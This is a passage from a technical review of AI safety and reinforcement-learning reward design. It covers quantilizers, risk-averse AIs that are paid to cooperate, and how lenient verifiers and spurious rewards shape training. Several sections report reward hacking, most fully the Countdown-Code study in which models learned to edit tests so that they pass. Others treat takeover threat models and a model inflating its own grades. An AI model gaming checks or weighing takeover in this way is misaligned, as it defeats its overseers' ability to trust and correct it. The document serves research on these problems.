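Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2015, also chooses at random, but from the better part of a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take in the same situation. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top 10% of that distribution. At q = 1, a q-quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions people might take.

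Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind its safety guarantee. If D(a) is an action's probability in the base distribution, a quantilizer chooses that action with probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose people take a disastrous shortcut once in 100,000 decisions, and it does 10,000 units of harm each time, for an average of 0.1 units per decision. A maximiser takes the shortcut every time if it earns the highest reward. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its average harm is at most 1 unit per decision, even if the designers don't know the shortcut exists.

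*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, uses this property to answer the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If people rarely hand over decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. MIRI also warns that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and works poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the bound compounds with each choice. An agent that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely than under the base distribution.

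Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. He divides true performance into the proxy reward and an unknown remainder, which he assumes averages at least −k over human demonstrations. In a related post, *When to use quantilization*, he explains that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't omit mistakes they often make themselves. If the remainder is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at most k/q below its proxy reward. If the remainder can be as high as c, the possible shortfall grows by (1 − q)c/q. With q = 0.1, k = 0.2 and c = 1, the possible shortfall rises from 2 to 11, because large unmeasured benefits in some demonstrations can offset large unmeasured harms in others when the remainder is averaged. If the remainder has no upper limit, the guarantee fails.

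He then trained approximate quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, hopping, and playing video pinball. Agents trained to maximise the proxy earned a high proxy reward but performed badly on every task. The hopping agent, for example, earned reward for leaning forward and learned to fall over. Quantilizers did better than these maximisers, but plain imitation of all the demonstrations is a fairer baseline. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

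Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximiser limited to short plans. Suppose q is about one in a million, or 2⁻²⁰, and plans drawn at random from the base distribution are put in a numbered list. A plan from the top millionth should appear within the first million or so, and its number takes about 20 bits to write. So a perfect optimiser that can output only 20 bits, plus a fixed allowance for describing the list, could do about as well as the quantilizer. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the quantilizer could also do about as well as the 20-bit optimiser, up to a similar allowance. If limiting a superintelligent system to 20 bits of output would not make it safe, it is hard to see why quantilizing would.

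The reverse inference, that a short plan is also a common one, is the weak point. "Build a maximiser" is a short plan, but people hardly ever carry it out, so it could be far rarer than one in a million in a distribution of human actions. A length-limited optimiser might choose it, while the quantilizer almost never would. Two agents can achieve the same proxy reward while doing very different amounts of harm.

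The cost bound gives little protection against faults already common in the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since it makes no reply more than n times as likely, yet it led to overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But it is simple to approximate one for single replies by drawing 100 replies from a language model, scoring them and picking one of the top ten at random. This makes no reply more than ten times as likely as before. Long tasks are harder because that factor of ten compounds over successive steps.

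### Risk-averse AIs

A flattening reward can also change which risks an agent takes. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have. The purpose is not to make an AI stop wanting resources, but to make a small, reliable payment more attractive to a misaligned AI than an attempt to take over the world. Forethought's preferred utility for wealth w is

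$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

This never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability s and leave the AI with nothing if it failed, while people would honour a promised payment of x dollars with probability p. Success is worth almost 1, so the AI prefers to cooperate if p(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than s, which means

$$x > \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-s}$$

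With α = 0.01, s = 50% and p = 51%, about $394 is enough. Forethought converts this lump sum into a wage of about 10 cents a day. If s is 10% and p is 90%, about $12 is enough. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would require almost the whole universe in the first case.

No payment will persuade the AI to cooperate if it considers a successful takeover at least as likely as being paid. Its utility curve is nearly flat for large prizes, so its decision depends almost entirely on the probabilities. Too much risk aversion can also lead the AI to steal small amounts. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but at α = 0.1 it steals, because stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51.

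Diminishing returns could make an AI more likely to use up the world's resources to make sure it had completed a task, although a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that they would also prevent this. At α = 0.01, an AI with $2,000 loses less than 0.0001 in utility by spending half of it. The AI will therefore spend that much if the extra certainty about its task is worth 0.009, as in the paperclip example.

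Another reader objected that risk-averse AIs would rebel only when they were almost sure to win, so people would lose the warning that failed attempts provide. The response was that people could pay AIs to reveal their misalignment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one commenter argued that risk-seeking AIs might be preferable, because a failed takeover is clearer evidence than a confession. A reply in LessWrong's discussion of *Risk-averse AIs* was that payments could also buy other help with safety, without risking a successful takeover. In another reply on *Risk-averse AIs*, one of the proposal's defenders was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse.

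### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent for its objective to be safe. The agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They compare its performance with two baselines. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these baselines.

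Their main theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that a safe proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r\*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best objective that could be chosen without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. Bern(v) is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability v. p_att is the highest average chance, across all specific outcomes, that a capable agent could bring the outcome about if it tried. If p_att is low, the proxy must identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

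Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p_att is one in a million. The proxy then needs about 2.3 million bits. A preference judgement supplies at most one bit, so the 66,000 comparisons used to train DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model would fall far short. But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, and a reward model's pretraining text might supply more. Marklund and colleagues think realistic requirements are vastly larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

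The theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, which is plainly untrue of human preferences. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that today's systems are usually trained and then frozen, and don't explicitly maximise an objective when people use them.

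A capped reward still meets the theorem's conditions. The proxy can be any function of outcomes that has a highest-ranked outcome, then a second-highest and so on, with ties allowed. Capping the total reward for an outcome produces another such function, and adds no information about what people want unless the designers use that information to choose the cap. The same reasoning covers a utility that falls past a target, if the utility is applied to each outcome. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents fall outside the theorem because they don't maximise expected proxy reward, but this doesn't prove they are safe.

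A capped agent can reach its maximum in many ways, some of them harmless. In the model, the agent breaks these ties using a fixed list of possible results that is unrelated to their true value, so the tie-breaking doesn't favour harmless options. This assumption would not hold for an agent that broke ties in favour of doing nothing unusual. A KL penalty can similarly favour ordinary methods, including for a language model with a capped reward.

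Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for agents that a KL penalty holds close to harmless, uninformed behaviour. Some proxy and some penalty strength let the agent do better than that behaviour, however little information the designers can provide, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are truly better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find that proxy or penalty strength. They also suggest updating the objective as people watch the agent work, which would remove the assumption that the objective is fixed.

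## What does a model learn from a check that is too lenient?

A lenient check rewards outputs that fall short, unlike a cap, which limits the reward for the best outputs. A verifier may pass a wrong output, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. A reward may give partial credit for meeting some of a task's requirements. A scoring rule may treat a wrong answer the same as no answer, so that guessing carries no penalty.

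### False passes and false failures

A verifier can pass a wrong output (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). If both errors occur at random, they weaken the training signal without changing its direction. A verifier that passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones still gives correct outputs 0.7 more reward on average, so the policy still learns the task, but more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier.

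Verifier errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones, and their effect depends on whether the verifier fails correct outputs or passes wrong ones. Suppose a verifier fails correct programs written in an unusual style. Training makes that style rarer, so the error comes up less often, and the policy can still earn full reward with correct programs in other styles. However, the policy's outputs become less varied, and on prompts where every correct output fails, all outputs get the same reward and provide no training signal. If the verifier instead passes a certain kind of wrong output, the policy earns full reward for it, so training makes it more common. A false-pass rate measured before training can therefore be much lower than the rate later on.

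### How false passes grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this growth mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against a verifier. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct output, and training that follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the average reward rises by half, but the share of correct outputs falls from 48% to 45%.

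In the simplest case, the policy can write a correct reply, a wrong reply that the verifier accepts (a false pass), or a reply that the verifier rejects. Training reinforces an accepted reply in proportion to how often the policy already writes it, so the more common of the two accepted replies becomes even more common relative to the other. If the policy writes the correct reply 30% of the time, the false pass 60% and the rejected reply 10%, the next update makes the correct reply less likely, even though the verifier accepts it. Both accepted replies get the same reward, as they would under a hard cap, so nothing in the reward reverses this shift.

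In a neural network, different replies share parameters, so reinforcing one also affects others. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct outputs, false passes and rejected outputs. The share of false passes among accepted outputs grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q, so an increase in false passes can lead to further increases. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, depends partly on the rejected replies. Suppose rejected replies are short, correct ones are longer, and false passes are longer still. A policy that learns to avoid rejection by writing more will then drift toward false passes. If false passes are the shortest, learning to write more will move the policy away from them.

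They tested the formula on a simulated task with eight prompts and 48 possible replies to each. The policy started with two-thirds of its replies accepted, and only the share of false passes among them varied:

| False passes among accepted replies at the start | First term | Second term | Sum | Share of correct replies during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises throughout |
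| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Falls throughout |

Here the share of false passes initially grows if it starts above 25%. This threshold depends on the first term, so no single level is safe in every case. At a starting share of 30%, correct replies increased throughout when only the rejected replies were changed to make the first term −3, but declined after a brief rise when the first term was changed to +1. A small neural network produced the same three patterns as the table.

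Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal false passes. Two worlds could have the same verifier and identical prompts, replies, rewards and updates, even though every accepted reply is correct in one and half are wrong in the other. A monitor that sees only this record must reach the same verdict in both, though one with independent knowledge of the task might do better. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct replies. In the simulation with a neural network, a gradient penalty like the one Ackermann and colleagues used did not stop false passes from growing, but a correction based on audits did.

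If the verifier also rejects some correct outputs, the share of correct outputs can fall even as false passes become rarer. This happens when training removes wrongly rejected outputs faster than it adds correctly accepted ones.

### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, to convert six digits into twelve. A table in each prompt gives the pair of digits that replaces each 1 or 2. The verifier checks only the last pair, and each prompt also contains a wrong answer that the verifier would accept.

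They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of correct answers, false passes and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. The results after GRPO are averages over five runs:

| Mix of correct, false-pass and rejected examples | Stage | Accepted | Correct | False passes among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
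| 40 / 40 / 20 | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

False passes replaced nearly all the correct answers after only 320 sampled answers per run. Both mixes contained as many correct answers as false passes, but the fine-tuned models already favoured false passes, presumably because they were easier to produce. Since both models started with this preference and ended up exploiting the verifier, the experiment can't show whether a better starting mix would have prevented the exploitation. The only evidence for that comes from the simulated task.

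### Countdown-Code

In the digit task, the researchers deliberately taught the model to produce false passes. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a case where examples of false passes entered the training data by accident. Their task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7.

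The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. In training, it earns a reward if the returned test passes, plus a basic reward for format. The team also checked each reply against the original puzzle to get the true reward, which they used only for measurement. If a reply passes the test but fails this check, the model altered something it should have left alone.

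The team trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at solving the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. The test was lenient, so it also passed solutions in which o4-mini had cheated, as it sometimes did when it could not find an answer. These cheating solutions made up about 1.2% of the data, fewer than 200 examples.

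After fine-tuning, the models hardly ever exploited the test. Reinforcement learning then raised the exploitation rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to between 80% and 90%, and in a final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96%. Both models solved fewer puzzles as their exploitation rates rose. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same fine-tuning, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

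For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the team repeated the training without the contaminated examples. Exploitation stayed near zero, and the model went on to solve about 78% of the puzzles. (Penalties for detected tampering also reduced exploitation.)

This growth from almost nothing seems to conflict with the three-reply example, in which the rarer accepted reply loses ground. This is probably because the overall average hides differences between puzzles. On a puzzle the model cannot solve, only a false pass earns the reward, however rare it is. The team sampled eight replies per puzzle, so a single false pass among seven failures would get an advantage of 2.65. Once the model has learned the exploit on hard puzzles, it can also use it on easy ones.

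To test the effect of contamination, the team fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploitation rate of about 80% in every case, and got there sooner with more contamination. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. At 10% and 20%, both reached 45% to 52%.

The proportion of exploits in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's exploit rate stayed below 20% after training on nearly 200 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. Honest examples may also make exploits less likely. Qwen2.5-3B's exploit rate reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, compared with about 20% after fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest.

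### When wrong answers cost nothing

A verifier that makes no mistakes can still encourage wrong answers if it scores them the same as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the benchmarks developers use to compare models, and the same reasoning applies to a training reward.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or no answer scores 0. A model with a chance c of being right scores c points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than not answering whenever c is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. If a group of four replies contains one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know", GRPO gives the "I don't know" reply the same advantage as the wrong guesses, −0.58.

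Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when c is greater than t. The last three columns show the average reward for answering:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 95% chance |
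|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the four replies earn 1, −1, −1 and 0. The honest reply's advantage is now 0.30, so training makes it slightly more likely.

A high threshold also discourages correct answers. At t = 0.9, a model that would be right 80% of the time scores higher by not answering. The policies that learned to deflect nearly every question under a Llama reward model are an extreme example of such caution. The penalty's effectiveness is also limited by how well the model can judge its chance of being right. If it can't tell the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, it has to treat them all the same way.

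### The case for softer rewards

Strict checks can also leave a model with too little to learn from. Suppose a prompt has six requirements and the policy meets each of them half the time, independently of the others. It meets all six in an average of one reply out of 64, so 88% of groups of eight replies contain no complete success. GRPO learns nothing from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward, whereas partial credit would nearly always score some replies higher than others.

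*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form of partial credit for instructions that are hard to check exactly. One language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Another, the verifier, answers each question about a reply, and the reward is the share answered yes. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a reply that breaks only the last rule earns two-thirds of the reward.

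Averaging a verifier's answers to several questions makes the reward less noisy, as long as its errors on different questions are not strongly correlated, but it also rewards incomplete replies. Dash and colleagues measured both effects with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as the verifier. When it judged whole replies, it passed 47.7% of those that met every requirement and 33.8% of those that did not, a gap of about 14 percentage points. When it judged single requirements, it answered yes for 87.3% of those that were met and 28.3% of those that were not.

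A complete reply therefore earns 0.87 on average from the checklist. A reply that misses one of three requirements earns 0.68, which widens the gap to 0.20, but one that misses one of six earns 0.77, which narrows it to 0.10. Partial credit does least to discourage a single omission from a long list. (The 47.7% probably understates the quality of the overall judgements, because the verifier may also have rejected replies for faults that the exact rules ignore.)

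Partial credit can also favour the wrong policy. A policy that always meets five of six requirements never completes the task but earns 0.83, while one that meets all six 70% of the time and two the rest of the time averages 0.80. Dash and colleagues reduce the credit for incomplete replies by a constant factor in one version of their method. Halving that credit would give the first policy 0.42 and the second 0.75.

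They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check:

| Source of reward | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one judgement per reply | 80.80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one judgement per reply | 85.58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 85.00% |
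| Exact rules | 88.92% |

A noisy verifier produced a large improvement even without exact rules. The checklist added 3.4 points with the weaker verifier but nothing with the stronger one, so partial credit does not explain the whole gain. Each score is the best from several learning rates, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

Better checklists also led to higher scores. In shorter runs with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, the model scored 75.1% with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the prompts' true requirements.

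Leniency can also develop during training if the model marks its own replies. It can then get more reward by answering yes more often, without writing better replies. When Dash and colleagues tried this without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They stabilised training by also teaching the model to mark labelled examples correctly and by penalising yes answers on replies that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, well short of the results with a separate verifier.

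A verifier can also use a finer scale. When a language model scores a reply from 1 to 20, it assigns a probability to every score, but evaluators usually keep only the score it writes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all 20 scores, weighted by their probabilities. In comparisons of attempts at command-line tasks, single scores tied 26.7% of the time and averaged scores never did.

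Scoring that breaks ties can still favor the wrong attempt. The team judged one pair of attempts 100 times. Single scores from 1 to 5 ranked the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaged scores on the 20-point scale ranked it higher 77 times and lower 23 times.

Graded scores also sped up reinforcement learning. On a simulated robotics task, training without them took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate, and the final success rate was 69% instead of 76%. On mathematics problems, training without them took about 1.1 times as many steps. In both experiments, Kwok and colleagues added the graded score to an exact reward for success, so the results don't show that graded scores can replace an exact check.

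A small weight does not always limit the graded score's influence. If every answer in a group is wrong and all are equally well formatted, their rewards differ only because of the graded score. GRPO then cancels the weight when it divides by the standard deviation, so the verifier's errors have the most influence on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

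## What does a model learn when reward is decoupled from the task?

Even a lenient verifier usually rewards correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Other rewards depend only on an answer's layout or on chance, yet training on them can raise test scores. In a different kind of decoupling, designers deliberately separate an agent's action from the feedback on that action, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the feedback.

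### Random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO. They changed only the reward, then measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems:

| Reward | What earns a point | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
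| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's commonest answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Changing the odds of the coin toss affected how fast the model improved, but it still improved by about the same amount. When no reply could earn a point, the model did not change.

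Of the three rewards at the bottom of the table, only the coin toss is independent of the reply. The wrong-answer reward still requires a reply to reach a definite answer that the model finds plausible, and much of the reasoning behind such an answer may be sound.

The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the wrong-answer reward, but Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse with the weaker rewards. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward depended on correct answers.

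Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to what they call code reasoning, in which a model writes Python code as part of its answer without being able to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Prompts and rewards that deliberately encouraged code also raised accuracy.

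This habit cannot account for the whole gain of 21.4 points. The figures imply a starting accuracy of 49.4%. If answers with and without code each stayed as accurate as before, using code in 90% of answers would raise the total to 57.6%, and using it in every answer would raise it to only 60.9%. The model must therefore also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

### How a random reward moves a policy

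Suppose a coin toss decides the reward for each of 16 replies. About half win, so GRPO gives them advantages near 1 and gives the others advantages near −1. As with the four programs in the coding example, each reply's advantages average out at zero over many tosses, and so do the updates:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = 0$$

The average splits into two factors because the advantage A does not depend on the reply y. The first factor is zero because wins and losses are equally likely, and the second is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. A single run still drifts because the tosses don't cancel exactly.

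Ratio clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability past set limits, disturbs this balance. Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and a rarer one has 5%. If the common token gets a negative advantage and falls to 93%, the rare one rises to 7%, which is 1.4 times its old probability and above the usual limit of 1.2. In later updates on the same batch, the upper clip removes the gradient from positive advantages for the rare token but not from negative ones, so the updates push its probability down on average.

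If the common token instead rises from 95% to 97%, the rare one falls from 5% to 3%, below the lower limit of 4% (0.8 times its old probability). Clipping then removes the effect of further negative advantages for the rare token but not of positive ones, so the average update raises its probability. The upper limit never affects the common token, because a probability of 95% cannot grow by 20%.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result in terms of entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. A 90–10 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33, and a 99–1 choice has 0.06. For an idealised update with random rewards, they show that the change in entropy H is approximately proportional to

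$$p\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; q\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here p is the total probability of the tokens below the lower limit, and q is that of the tokens above the upper limit. S is the average of −log π over each set, so it is larger for sets of rarer tokens. The entropy H is the same average over all tokens. When both sets consist of unusually rare tokens, S is larger than H for each set, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip reduces it.

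In the two-token example, the upper clip's term is 0.168 after the common token's probability falls, and the lower clip's term is 0.101 after that probability rises by the same amount. The upper clip has more effect because the rare token is more probable above its upper limit than below its lower limit. Park and colleagues also found that the upper clip had more effect in training with equal limits, so entropy fell.

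The argument depends on the policy usually giving most of the probability to one token. At the start of training on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave one token at least 90% probability at 78% of positions. A model with random weights instead spreads probability almost evenly across tokens, and its entropy stayed roughly constant when it was trained with random rewards.

They also measured each clip's effect separately by making four copies of a partly trained model and giving each copy the same next update with a different combination of clips. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. This test used ordinary rewards, so the effect is not limited to coin-toss rewards.

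### Whether clipping explains the gains

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism unresolved. In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they say amplifies behaviour that was already common before training. For Qwen2.5-Math, that behaviour includes code reasoning, which happens to correlate with correct answers. In other models, the common behaviour may be no better than the alternatives.

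Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times the size of the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, which improved with no clipping bias. The calculation compares absolute sizes, but the larger part changes sign with the coin tosses and largely cancels over many updates, while a small correction that always pushes in the same direction adds up.

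Chen and colleagues agree with Park and colleagues that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but the two groups disagree about the consequences. Park and colleagues suggest that lower entropy is the main effect of training on random rewards, and that it in turn influences reasoning. However, they saw entropy fall in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, while Shao and colleagues found gains mainly in Qwen. In Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping, entropy and accuracy rose together, so a gain does not require lower entropy. Lower entropy is also not sufficient for a gain, since accuracy fluctuated without much improvement when they trained the same model with clipping on harder competition problems.

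Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards go to the wrong replies. If n of G replies are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an average of

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

in total advantage (before division by the standard deviation), compared with accurate rewards. With 16 replies, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. They add that for a model that is usually right, wrongly rewarded errors make up a smaller part of the loss.

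The formula also gives 1.75 when only two replies are correct. The loss always equals the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct replies, so random rewards don't favor correct replies on average at any level of ability. This mathematical model can help explain why strong models have steadier accuracy, but not why their accuracy rises.

### Memorised test problems

A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data already included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that the 7-billion-parameter version could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training might make a model repeat memorised solutions more consistently, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains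 from spurious rewards to memorisation shortcuts of this kind.

Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the training data for all the tested models had been collected, weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

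Contamination alone doesn't explain every result. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also have seen the test, gained less. However, Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination. Their comparison therefore shows that having seen the test is not enough to produce the gain, but it doesn't show whether a model that hasn't seen the test can make the same gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

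Some of the reported gains may also come from measuring the untrained models badly. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a post on LessWrong, examines seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and finds that most report starting scores far below the official ones. A model that only learns to answer in the expected format can then appear to have improved at mathematics. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant prompt could raise its starting score.

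### What the starting model contributes

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test answers. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) from the original training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had begun training on selected, more task-focused text.

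They collected replies from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards and trained both checkpoints on the same replies and rewards, with 16 runs per combination:

| Source of replies | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
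| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the replies cannot fully explain the gains. The effect of random updates also depended on something the model had already learned.

The best runs overstate how well random rewards work. When the later checkpoint trained on its own fresh replies, it gained 26.8 points on average, but most of that gain came from four of the eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Picking out the best run also requires correct answers, which brings back the information that the random reward left out.

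In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained any mathematics to learn from, so the model probably improved by answering more consistently. They acknowledge that the mechanism could be this superficial.

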